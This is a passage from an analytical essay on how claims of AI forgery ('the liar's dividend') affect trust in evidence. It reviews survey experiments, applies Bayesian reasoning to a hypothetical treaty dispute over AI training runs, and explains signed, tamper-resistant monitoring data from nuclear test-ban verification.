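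In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks while others read its transcript. The table shows the gain in support compared with silence, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

| Evidence | Creating uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
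|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a claim of misinformation. In the November 2022 repeat, the figures were 58 per cent with no response and about 49 per cent with the claim.

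Denial worked much less well against video, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that denial works against text. In the first experiment, the gap between text and video was barely statistically significant, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.041 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Schiff and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in wording may explain part of the gap. Politicians facing a transcript called the story false and misleading, while those facing a video called it a deepfake, which is a bolder claim because it implies that somebody made the deepfake.

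The paper offers several possible reasons why rallying supporters was effective against video in November 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent, and the congressional elections had just taken place, which may have sharpened party feeling. The participants also came from a different survey company.

Another experiment compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim received 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, and the published p-value of 0.012 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.18. The claim received only 0.06 standard deviations more support than the plain denial, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.15, so the experiment did not show that mentioning misinformation makes a denial more effective.

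It is also unclear whether people who became more supportive had stopped believing the scandal. In the last experiment, the researchers asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44 per cent to 36 per cent after the appeal to uncertainty and to 35 per cent after the appeal to supporters. Three earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief, even where support rose. Perhaps some participants became more supportive because they admired a politician who fought back.

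Fact-checking may remove the gain. In the second experiment, some participants read the appeal to uncertainty followed by a fact-check that rejected it, and their support was about the same as when the accused stayed silent. However, the appeal alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, a borderline result, so there was little gain to remove. The fact-check also appeared immediately, whereas a real one might take days.

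### A newer experiment on video

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel argue that it was premature to conclude that video resists denial. They point out that participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and that people tend to trust information they have come across before. They therefore showed Germans genuine clips of two American state politicians, whom few of the viewers were likely to know.

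The experiment ran online in early 2024. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had 182 participants, whose average age was about 30 and 63 per cent of whom were students. Each watched a video of a politician slurring and imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or a statement from the politician that the video was a deepfake, and rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7.

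The politician from Texas scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. The politician from Connecticut scored 4.07 and 3.01. On average, scores were 1.22 points higher after the claim than after the apology, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.6. Participants who read the claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, by 0.94 points on another seven-point scale.

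The study had no group that heard nothing from the politician, so it can't separate the effect of the deepfake claim from the effect of the apology in these differences. The apology probably lowered ratings by itself, because it confirmed that the politician had been drunk at work. It also gave participants a good reason to think the video was real, since politicians seldom apologise for fakes. In the researchers' statistical analysis, suspicion of the video explained only 0.20 of the 1.22 points.

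The German and American results are therefore compatible. A politician caught on video can do better by lying than by confessing, but lying may work no better than keeping quiet. States accused of cheating on arms agreements rarely apologise, so comparing lying with silence is more useful for Corvia.

In a Dutch experiment reported in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, a senior European Commission official, promoting the EU's climate programme. Some then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained errors or that it was a deepfake made by the climate lobby. Both versions made the video less credible than it was to people who read no fact-check, and the effect was still present three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's average credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without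 a fact-check and 3.78 with the deepfake version.

However, people's support for the climate programme did not change. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder accusation of errors, though it did as much damage. This means somebody else can make the forgery claim on Corvia's behalf, in a format that readers associate with neutral checking. A government that already has grounds for its position may keep that position even if it comes to doubt one video.

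These viewers had not seen the video generators of late 2026. In their commentary, Schiff and colleagues suggested that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, also warns that the American experiments came before generative AI was widely popular. The German study, the latest of the video experiments, took place in early 2024, so its results cannot establish how people would react now.

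### Showing how a forgery could be made

Evidence in a treaty dispute resembles leaked messages more than political speeches. In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues asked 1,200 people to act as jurors in the trial of a governor accused of taking a bribe. The main evidence was a screenshot from a messaging app, with no digital signature to prove who had written the message. The defence said the screenshot was fake, and the researchers varied the support for that claim.

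The denial mostly failed when no evidence supported it. About two-thirds of participants found the screenshot convincing evidence of wrongdoing, although 70 per cent of all participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could. When the defence offered evidence that the message could have been forged, no more than 26 per cent found the screenshot convincing. Participants doubted it more after trying a forgery tool than after hearing expert cryptographers testify, and even learning that such a tool existed made a large difference.

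The courtroom setting may have exaggerated the contrast, because a defendant who offers no evidence can look guilty. Reitinger and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The result still suggests that Corvia would do better to demonstrate how such evidence could be faked than to repeat that AI can fake anything. It could invite journalists to use a program that writes messages in its engineers' style, or one that produces 120 days of realistic meter readings. Neither demonstration would show that anyone had forged Talland's evidence, but an audience might easily think it did.

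### Denials by governments

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested possible responses by governments accused of breaking international law. In September 2024 they asked roughly 2,800 Americans to imagine news reports that an unnamed foreign state had either invaded its neighbour or imprisoned opponents en masse. The state either declined to comment, denied the facts, attacked the law as obsolete, or argued that special circumstances justified the violation. The denials did not allege forgery; in the invasion story, for instance, the government blamed local separatists.

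Denying the facts lowered participants' certainty that the state was guilty by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and their willingness to punish it by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is close to the gain American politicians made against text reports. Pleading special circumstances reduced willingness to punish more than denial did, and attacking the law had no significant effect.

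Some participants then read a reply from a United Nations expert body. When the body said that physical evidence and eyewitnesses confirmed the invasion, denial no longer helped the accused state. Reminding participants that critics had accused the UN of bias did not measurably weaken the reply, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. The UN's reply only partly removed the benefit of pleading special circumstances. A guilty state might therefore do better to admit the computation and plead an emergency than to call the evidence fake. China did something similar in the distillation dispute when it defended the practice.

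Morse and Pratt repeated the test with 285 foreign-policy officials from nine countries, recruited through LinkedIn. As before, denial reduced the officials' willingness to punish, and a UN reply cancelled the effect, though the reduction fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Denial seemed to work only on officials from the Global South, and the plea of special circumstances only on those from the Global North. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. Only about 2 per cent of the people contacted took part, and 56 per cent of the final group were American.

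A false denial can also hurt a government if the truth comes out. *When "Fake News" Becomes Real* examines false denials by China's authoritarian government. According to Big Think, the official denial of a rumour about car registration made people believe the rumour less. People who learned that the rumour had been true believed the denial less and were slightly less satisfied with the government. A state might accept such a small penalty if it expects to finish a valuable training run before anyone proves its guilt.

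### Large or small?

Those who think the dividend is large can point out that a forgery claim takes one sentence to make and can persuade people beyond the speaker's supporters. In the American experiments, appeals to supporters raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Grohmann and colleagues consider false claims about video a potential threat to democracy. A researcher quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) fears that if lawyers keep calling real footage fake, jurors will give it "little or no weight". Dashti adds that a claim can weaken evidence even when judges do not accept the claim.

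The opposing argument is partly that the tactic is old, since Zorin called photographs fabricated without needing AI. The American experiment also could not distinguish the benefit of alleging misinformation from that of a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues suggest that liars may gain no more today than they used to, or that plain denials may also have become more effective because the public is generally more suspicious. Their experiment could not test the second explanation.

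Loyalty and reputation may also matter more than technology. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) studies Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who dismissed an authentic leaked recording as AI-generated in July 2023. Of 105 popular replies to his statement, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust and 1.9 per cent trust. Many cited his reputation. Others argued that AI could not yet produce the recording's private jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, an argument that weakens as voice generators improve.

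People also mostly rejected an AI-generated fake of Sudan's army chief, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. More often they distrusted the Israeli presenter who had posted it. Popular replies on social media show that a forgery claim can fail badly when the speaker has a poor reputation, but they come from unusually engaged people and so don't establish what the Sudanese public as a whole believed.

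Courts have long experience with disputed evidence. *Deepfakes in Court* argues that American judges can manage alleged AI material under the existing rules if they understand the technology. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford research group, reports that very few deepfakes have appeared in court and that judges have rejected them on familiar grounds. It also says that parties have begun using a false "deepfake defence", attacking authentic evidence without any supporting material. The University of Colorado Boulder notes that Tesla's lawyers tried this in a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash and failed.

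Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the liar's dividend. A liar may gain from any denial, but the dividend is only the gain that comes from the audience knowing evidence can be fabricated. Comparing a forgery claim with silence therefore overstates the dividend, and comparing it with an apology overstates it further. A plain denial is a fairer comparison, and the measured difference was small and uncertain. The mock-juror experiment came closest to isolating the dividend, because it changed what people learned about forgery while keeping the accusation the same. The effect in that experiment was large. On present evidence, vague talk of AI fakes adds little to an ordinary denial, but a convincing demonstration of how someone could have forged a particular item may add a great deal.

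### From voters to diplomats and inspectors

Most participants in these experiments judged a politician, alone and within minutes, with nothing at stake. Diplomats have instructions, allies, and staff who can make enquiries. The officials in Morse and Pratt's experiment responded much as the public did, which is some reason to expect diplomats to form similar first impressions, but those officials were giving private opinions rather than casting their governments' votes. None of the experiments tested inspectors, who can ask for original files and compare them with other records. Simply calling evidence fake should therefore sway inspectors less than it swayed the participants, while a demonstration of forgery would give them something specific to check.

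The form of the evidence is less encouraging for an accuser, because it is closer to the transcripts, against which denial worked, than to the videos. Williamson suggests that journalists and fact-checkers use video where they can, but nobody can film a training run in a way that shows how many operations it used. Most compliance evidence is technical and reaches the public as text or annotated images. Newspaper readers would learn of Corvia's power consumption from a sentence or a chart, need arrows and captions to recognise the cooling plant in the satellite photograph, and read the engineer's message as plain text.

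The comparison is imperfect because none of these experiments used satellite photographs or sensor readings. Participants who read a transcript also had only one account of the scandal, whereas Talland has three pieces of evidence from separate sources that agree. That agreement should make denial harder, but only if the audience hears about all three and understands that they are independent. The UN result also suggests that a firm public finding by the treaty body would do much to counter Corvia's denial, while a statement that the body could not rule out manipulation would probably do much less. In Corvia's case, the treaty body also installed the disputed meter, so Corvia would be accusing the same institution that had to answer the claim.

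Even a small effect on opinion could decide the outcome. Suppose the treaty body has 30 members, a finding against Corvia needs 20 votes, and 21 governments would have supported it if Corvia had stayed silent. If two of them use the forgery claim as an excuse to abstain, the finding fails.

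## How far a forgery claim should move a fair judge

The survey experiments measured how much forgery claims change people's beliefs. Judging whether those beliefs change too much also requires a standard for weighing evidence, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory.

### The Corvia case in numbers

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 that Corvia cheated mean one chance in ten. A judge starts from the odds that seemed reasonable before the evidence appeared and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false:

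odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The figures for Corvia below are all assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the judge begins with odds of 1 to 9 that Corvia is guilty, and Talland presents one exhibit, the satellite image. If Corvia is guilty, the chance that such an image would turn up is only 0.5, because satellites miss things and hosts hide them. If Corvia is innocent, the chance is 0.005, mostly because analysts sometimes misread a picture. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, so the odds become 100 to 9 and the judge's belief in Corvia's guilt rises from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent.

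Easier forgery makes such an image more likely to appear even if Corvia is innocent. Suppose there is now one chance in ten that somebody would try to frame an innocent Corvia, and a 45 per cent chance that the forgery would pass the available checks. With honest mistakes included, the chance of seeing the image if Corvia is innocent rises from 0.005 to about 0.05. The likelihood ratio falls to 10, so even before Corvia responds, the same image raises belief in its guilt to only about 53 per cent.

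*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes the same loss in scientific research. It argues that genuine results nearly always look convincing, so the value of looking convincing depends on how often false results do too. One example is AI that reconstructs what a person saw from their brain activity. If 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions look realistic and so do 90 per cent of spurious ones, realism has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. A harder test is whether the reconstruction identifies the right picture among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, the ratio is 90. A forged photograph can easily look real, so Corvia's judge should likewise look for a test that a forgery would probably fail.

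Improving an exhibit's appearance does not make it stronger evidence. Processing a record cannot add information about its subject, according to a theorem of information theory cited by Kamitani and Shirakawa. Talland's arrows and sharpened edges may help people see what is in the photograph, but they are no reason to be more confident that the hall exists.

Selective release can weaken an exhibit even when nobody forges anything. Suppose Talland's analysts examined 20 pictures, each with an independent 0.005 chance of wrongly appearing to show a second hall, and published only the most incriminating one. If Corvia were innocent, the chance of finding at least one misleading picture would be nearly 10 per cent. Even if the analysts were certain to find an incriminating picture when Corvia was guilty, the likelihood ratio would be only about 10. The judge therefore needs to know how many pictures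 Talland examined.

### Independent exhibits

Talland's second exhibit is the log from the power meter. If the log is as strong as the photograph now is and independent of it, the judge multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 again, and belief in Corvia's guilt returns to about 92 per cent. The two exhibits are independent if, whether Corvia is guilty or innocent, the appearance of one does not make the other more likely.

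A forger who had invented a photograph of a second hall would have good reason to invent a matching log. Suppose a real violation produces such a log half the time. If a forger would supply one just as often, the log is equally likely to appear whether Corvia is guilty or innocent, and belief in its guilt stays at 53 per cent. If a forger would supply one nine times in ten, the log lowers that belief to about 38 per cent.

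This odd result has a parallel in police work. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models witnesses who view a line-up and all pick the same suspect. Each witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the police have run a biased line-up, in which each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three, because such perfect agreement suggests a biased line-up.

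Counting exhibits is therefore less useful than asking what it would have taken to forge them together. Talland's photograph came from a commercial company and the log from the treaty body's meter, so forging both would have meant deceiving or penetrating two organisations. The engineer's message agrees with the photograph, but that means little if the photograph was already public, because anyone who had seen it could have written a matching message. The message would count for more if it had mentioned the second hall before any outsider knew of it.

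Tests for forgery can share errors too. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran three freely available detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images and 2,000 real photographs. At least one detector flagged 95.7 per cent of the AI images, but also 20.7 per cent of the real photographs. Requiring two detectors to agree cut false alarms to 1.7 per cent and the share of AI images caught to 69.5 per cent. This raised the likelihood ratio of a positive result from less than 5 to about 42. Still, if the detectors' errors had been independent, two would have agreed in wrongly flagging only about 0.9 per cent of the real photographs.

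The images came from social media and a photo-sharing site, so the rates may not apply to satellite pictures. At those rates, if Corvia could run all three detectors and quote whichever one suited it, it would have a scientific-looking reason to reject about one genuine photograph in five.

### What denying and refusing reveal

Corvia now says that the photograph is fake. If 95 per cent of guilty states and 99 per cent of innocent ones would say so, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, and a fair judge's belief that Corvia is guilty falls from 53 to about 52 per cent. The denial is very weak evidence of innocence because almost any accused state would deny the charge.

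Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a liar loses nothing and risks nothing by sending. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts it with situations in which liars lose something by lying or may be caught. A forgery claim stops being cheap talk when the accused state makes it specific enough to check. Corvia might say that the shadows in the photograph are wrong for the stated time and release its own measurements of the site. Suppose half of innocent states would do something like this, but only a tenth of guilty ones, because experts might expose the lie. Corvia's doing so would then lower belief in its guilt from 53 to about 18 per cent, even before anyone checked the shadows.

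Refusing an inspection can also be evidence of guilt. If 90 per cent of guilty states and 30 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of guilt from 53 to about 77 per cent. On the same assumptions, agreeing would lower it to about 14 per cent. Agreement counts this much only if the inspection is prompt, since a guilty state that could postpone the visit for three months would have less reason to refuse.

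The 30 per cent figure matters a great deal, and innocent states do have reasons to refuse inspection. A data centre may hold customers' data, valuable model designs or military work that the treaty permits. A War on the Rocks analysis of a possible agreement between the United States and China on training runs warns that each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A government may also fear that if it opens a site in response to forged evidence, rivals will forge more to get into other sites. Refusal can mislead outsiders badly. Iraq stopped cooperating with United Nations weapons inspectors in 1998, but searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

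If 80 per cent of innocent states would refuse, Corvia's refusal would raise belief only from 53 to about 56 per cent. An accuser can therefore learn more from a refusal if it requests a less intrusive inspection. Suppose Talland proposed that neutral inspectors count the cooling units and trace the power cables without entering the computer halls. If only 10 per cent of innocent states would refuse this, but 90 per cent of guilty states still would, a refusal would raise belief to about 91 per cent.

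### Justified doubt and rhetoric

The fall from 92 to 53 per cent is justified if the assumptions about forgery are right. It follows from the state of technology and the likely number of forgers, so a well-informed judge would make the adjustment without hearing from Corvia. When Corvia then announces that AI can fake anything, the judge has already taken that into account. A judge who divides the odds by ten a second time ends up at 10 per cent, as if Talland had never produced the photograph. The announcement itself justifies only a fall from 53 to 52 per cent, and any further fall is due to rhetoric.

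Some listeners don't know how easy forgery has become, so they learn something from being told. That may explain part of the mock-juror result, but most of those participants already thought they could fake a screenshot. Trying a forgery tool probably also made forgery feel more likely to them in this case, though it gave them little reason to believe it was.

Philosophers disagree about how much doubt is reasonable. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. He compares them to harmless king snakes that resemble venomous coral snakes. Where the mimics are common, a snake's colouring is a less reliable sign of danger. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies that deepfakes may increase the number of false positives and still pose a negligible threat. In Corvia's case, if forgery raised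 the 0.005 only to 0.006, belief would fall from 92 to 90 per cent. The dispute is partly about how much forgery increases false positives, which is likely to differ between a video of a celebrity and a reading from a sealed meter.

*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) offers a way to choose that number. Harris argues that doubt should depend on how likely convincing fakes of the relevant kind are to exist. A video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, because few people would bother to fake the platitude. He doesn't think the mere possibility of a convincing fake justifies doubt, since witnesses could always lie too and people still learn things from them. Nor does he count only fakes already in circulation, since a forger may be about to release one. By this standard, the large number of fake celebrity videos is a poor reason to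 doubt Talland's photograph, while a rival's plan to wreck the treaty would be a much better one.

### The accuser's record

Judges usually get evidence through an intermediary. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), a physicist's introduction to probability in criminal cases, accounts for the possibility that this witness is lying or mistaken. Its "lie factor" is the probability that the witness would report an item that does not exist, divided by the probability that the witness would report one that does. However strong the item seems, the likelihood ratio of the report cannot exceed one divided by the lie factor. If the lie factor is 0.001, a report of evidence worth a million to one is worth at most a thousand to one.

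The table applies his formula to the original photograph, which has a likelihood ratio of 100. The calculation assumes that Talland is the only possible forger and that the judge again starts at 10 per cent.

| Talland's lie factor | Likelihood ratio of its report | Belief in Corvia's guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 34 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

An accuser's history of deception therefore matters, and Zorin was entitled to mention the painted bomber of 1961. A judge should discount whatever depends on the accuser's word, but not evidence the judge can get independently. If the satellite company will supply the same image directly to any government that asks, Talland's record has almost no bearing on whether the image is real. The judge should also start with higher odds of guilt if Corvia has cheated on similar agreements before.

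Treaty bodies can send their own inspectors so that the evidence doesn't come from the accuser. Uppsala University (2026) found institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of the multilateral treaties in a dataset, compared with 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones, where the parties nearly always inspect each other. It argues that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An accused state would find it easier to attack the source of the evidence under an agreement between only two states.

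### When most genuine evidence is signed

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability. In its model, a voter sees a political recording that a detector has not flagged and that has no digital signature to show where it came from. The dividend is one minus the probability that the recording is genuine, so a recording that is 88 per cent likely to be genuine gives the person in it a dividend of 12 per cent.

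Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 recordings in circulation are synthetic and none carries a signature. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes misses 30. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings, it passes 665 of the 700 genuine ones. An unflagged recording is then about 96 per cent likely to be genuine. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the genuine recordings carry signatures that forgers cannot copy. Only 70 genuine recordings remain unsigned, and the detector passes about 67 of them along with the same 30 fakes. The probability that an unsigned, unflagged recording is genuine drops to 69 per cent. If the detector caught only 70 per cent of fakes, that probability would be about 42 per cent.

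Widespread signing thus protects signed evidence but makes genuine unsigned evidence easier to deny. Darapaneni and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because it gives people a reason to sign whatever they want others to believe. That reasoning applies well to Talland's meter log, since the treaty body could have fitted a meter that signs its readings. But sources who fear arrest tend to remove identifying details, so it applies poorly to the leaked message. The judge should compare the message with other leaks, which normally lack signatures, and not with all digital material in circulation.

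Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that most real voters do not revise their beliefs in this way. They also treat the share of fakes as fixed, although campaigns and platforms influence it. In a treaty dispute, a state that expected an accusation could raise that share by releasing crude forged evidence about its own data centres.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Two fair judges can agree on the strength of the evidence and still reach different verdicts because they started with different odds. The same problem affects software that detects AI-written essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that correctly identifies 95 per cent of human essays and 95 per cent of AI essays. If AI writes half of all essays, a flagged essay has a 95 per cent chance of being AI-written. If AI writes only 1 per cent, the chance is about 16 per cent. The table shows how the starting odds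 affect belief in Corvia's guilt when every exhibit is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Belief before the evidence | One exhibit | Two exhibits | Three exhibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

An ally of Corvia might honestly start at 1 per cent and a rival at 50. One exhibit moves them further apart, while three bring them close to agreement. But the third column assumes that the exhibits are independent, which is often the hardest thing to establish. Intelligence services may conceal how they obtained an item, so outsiders cannot tell whether two exhibits came from the same source.

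The likelihood ratios are uncertain too. Since no agreement on training runs exists, nobody has a record of how often states falsely accuse each other of breaking one. Experiments could supply some of the missing data. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring how often a convincing result appears when the thing claimed is absent. A treaty body could do this by hiring specialists to forge satellite images and meter readings, mixing the forgeries with real ones, and counting how many of the forgeries its analysts accept. That would replace the assumed 45 per cent with a measured rate, at least for forgers of similar skill. The experiment would not measure how often anyone would try to frame a state, which depends on politics.

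Finally, the members of a treaty body are governments with their own interests. One that sells chips to Corvia may claim that it initially put the chance of a violation at 1 per cent when it really put it at 20, or may believe the accusation and vote against it anyway. Bayes' rule cannot prevent this, but it can make it easier to detect. The body's technical staff could publish their estimate of the likelihood ratio and let each government choose its starting odds and how sure it needs to be. A government that still rejected the accusation would then have to explain whether it disputed the staff's estimate, had initially thought a violation very unlikely, or wanted more certainty before acting.

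## Producing monitoring data the accused cannot disown

The weight a judge gives Talland's power log depends on how easily somebody could have forged it, and engineers can settle much of that before any dispute begins. They can build a meter whose records nobody could forge without Corvia's help. Corvia could then hardly call the log fake, because its own equipment would have authenticated every reading. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot plausibly disown data it helped to authenticate.

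The method comes from nuclear arms control. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Simmons describes a problem that he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took up in the early 1970s. The United States hoped to put seismometers in boreholes on Soviet territory to detect any underground test that broke a proposed ban.

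### Why one secret key was not enough

The United States, as the monitor, needed to know that the readings came from its own instrument and that nobody had altered them. The Soviet Union, as the host, needed to read everything the instrument sent, since an encrypted transmission might contain more than seismic data. If the United States wanted its allies or the United Nations to act on a violation, they also needed good reason to trust the readings.

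At the time, the sender and receiver of a protected message normally shared one secret key. The sender used the key and the message to calculate a short code, which was attached to the message. The receiver repeated the calculation and compared the results. Anyone who changed the message without knowing the key would almost certainly get the code wrong. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues adapted this method for the boreholes. The instrument would send its readings unencrypted, with a code attached, and the Americans would give the host the key shortly afterwards so the host could check that the code concealed nothing. By using a new key for each block of data, they could cut the host's wait to roughly the time a signal takes to make two round trips to a satellite relay.

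The arrangement could satisfy the two rivals but not an outsider, because both rivals hold the same key and either could attach a valid code to a false record. The monitor could invent a record of an explosion, and the host could invent one showing no explosion. An arbiter who received both would have no way to choose between them.

Public-key cryptography, which researchers first discussed openly a few years later, made digital signatures possible. To sign a file, a computer calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then transforms the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against the file, but not to produce a signature. Mukhortova, in a poster on test-ban inspections, writes that codes made with a shared key protect a message's integrity and authenticity, while signatures can add non-repudiation.

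With this technique, the United States could seal a secret key in the borehole, in a package that would destroy the key if tampered with, and give the public key to everyone. Soviet officials could check each transmission before it left the country. But the Americans had made the secret key and could have kept a copy, so they could also have signed a false record of an explosion. The Soviets could therefore dismiss a genuine record as American disinformation, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Simmons considered this good enough only for a monitoring country that meant to respond alone, for example by leaving the treaty. Giving the only secret key to the Soviets would have been no better, because they could then have signed a false record showing no explosion.

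### A chain of signatures

Sandia considered building one key out of three secret parts, with the host, the monitor and an arbiter contributing one each. The logic was sound, but Simmons reports practical difficulties over trust in the equipment. The solution he describes lets each party trust only what it built:

1. The host, the monitor and the arbiter each build a signing device with its own secret key, and give the public key to the others.
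2. The devices go into the station together. The first signs the reading and passes the result to the second, which signs that and passes it to the third.
3. The record leaves the station with all three layers, and anyone who has the public keys can check each one.

A forger would need all three secret keys. Simmons (1988) concludes in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* that the parties could forge data undetectably only if all of them colluded, and that no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data.

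The second property matters most against a forgery claim. Suppose the host regrets a record and publishes its own secret key so that it can say anyone might have signed. The other two keys are still secret, so the host would have to accuse the monitor and the arbiter of conspiring. The monitor loses its proof only if all the other parties give away their keys. It would still know that the record was genuine, but it could not prove this to outsiders because it could have forged the record itself.

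An arbiter in this scheme can certify that a record could have come from the station under the agreed rules and that any other origin is extremely unlikely, but it cannot certify what happened underground. Simmons assumed that the sensor worked and considered only what people might do to the data afterwards. A signature shows that the data have not changed since signing, so if somebody causes the seismometer to produce a false reading, all three devices will sign it. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, therefore separates confidence in the monitoring equipment from confidence in the data it produces.

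*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, points out that a state could disown a signature by saying that the official in charge of the key had defected. The remedy was to generate the keys inside the package after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them. Each side might also suspect the other of building secret functions into its equipment, so several proposed procedures had one party make a number of identical devices and let the other take some apart.

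### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons found that a signature could carry a secret message. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to hide its Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos while letting the Soviet Union count them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, there would have been 100 missiles, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed a one-bit message indicating whether the silo held a missile. If the sensors could also have sent their positions, which takes only ten extra bits for 1,000 silos, Soviet planners would have known which silos to attack.

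Many signature schemes use a new random number each time, so one message has a great many valid signatures. A dishonest device can keep trying random numbers until the signature contains the ten bits it wants to send. This takes about a thousand attempts on average, according to *The Newton Channel* by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues. The host checks the signature, finds it valid and sees only the agreed message.

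A device can send much more if the receiver knows its signing key. In one widely studied scheme, ElGamal, the signature on a message *m* consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

Here *u* is the secret key, *r* is the random number and *p* is a public prime number. The host sees *m*, *x* and *y* but knows neither *u* nor *r*. A receiver who has *u* can solve the equation for *r*, so the device can send that receiver a hidden message by using it in place of the random number. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

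The host of an AI data centre would worry that a monitor's device could leak secrets through its signatures. A device that signed once a minute and hid ten bits in each signature could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 minutes, though it would be far too slow to copy a large AI model. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends signature schemes that use no random number, such as the deterministic form of RSA, because the device then cannot vary a signature to hide data in it.

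### How the test-ban network authenticates its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect explosions in the ground, the sea and the atmosphere, and to test the air for radioactive material. A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members and advised using it at every critical station.

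*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) describes the monitoring system built by the nuclear test-ban treaty's preparatory organisation. Each station signs its data with a secret key kept in tamper-resistant hardware. Stations that report continuously send their data in short frames. In the newer of two formats, each sensor's readings have a signature, the whole frame has another, and frames are numbered so the receiver can tell if one is missing. The organisation also signs the commands it sends to stations, so an intruder cannot recalibrate an instrument by impersonating the data centre in Vienna.

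The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that registers any intrusion, according to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). Seismic stations report in their data stream whether the vault or borehole is open. Security tokens generate the secret keys internally, and published lists record when each station's key was valid. Both the Vienna centre and the member states' own data centres check the signatures, and the Vienna centre excludes data that fail from event detection. The national checks are valuable because an early Sandia review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), identified the Vienna centre as a potential single point of failure.

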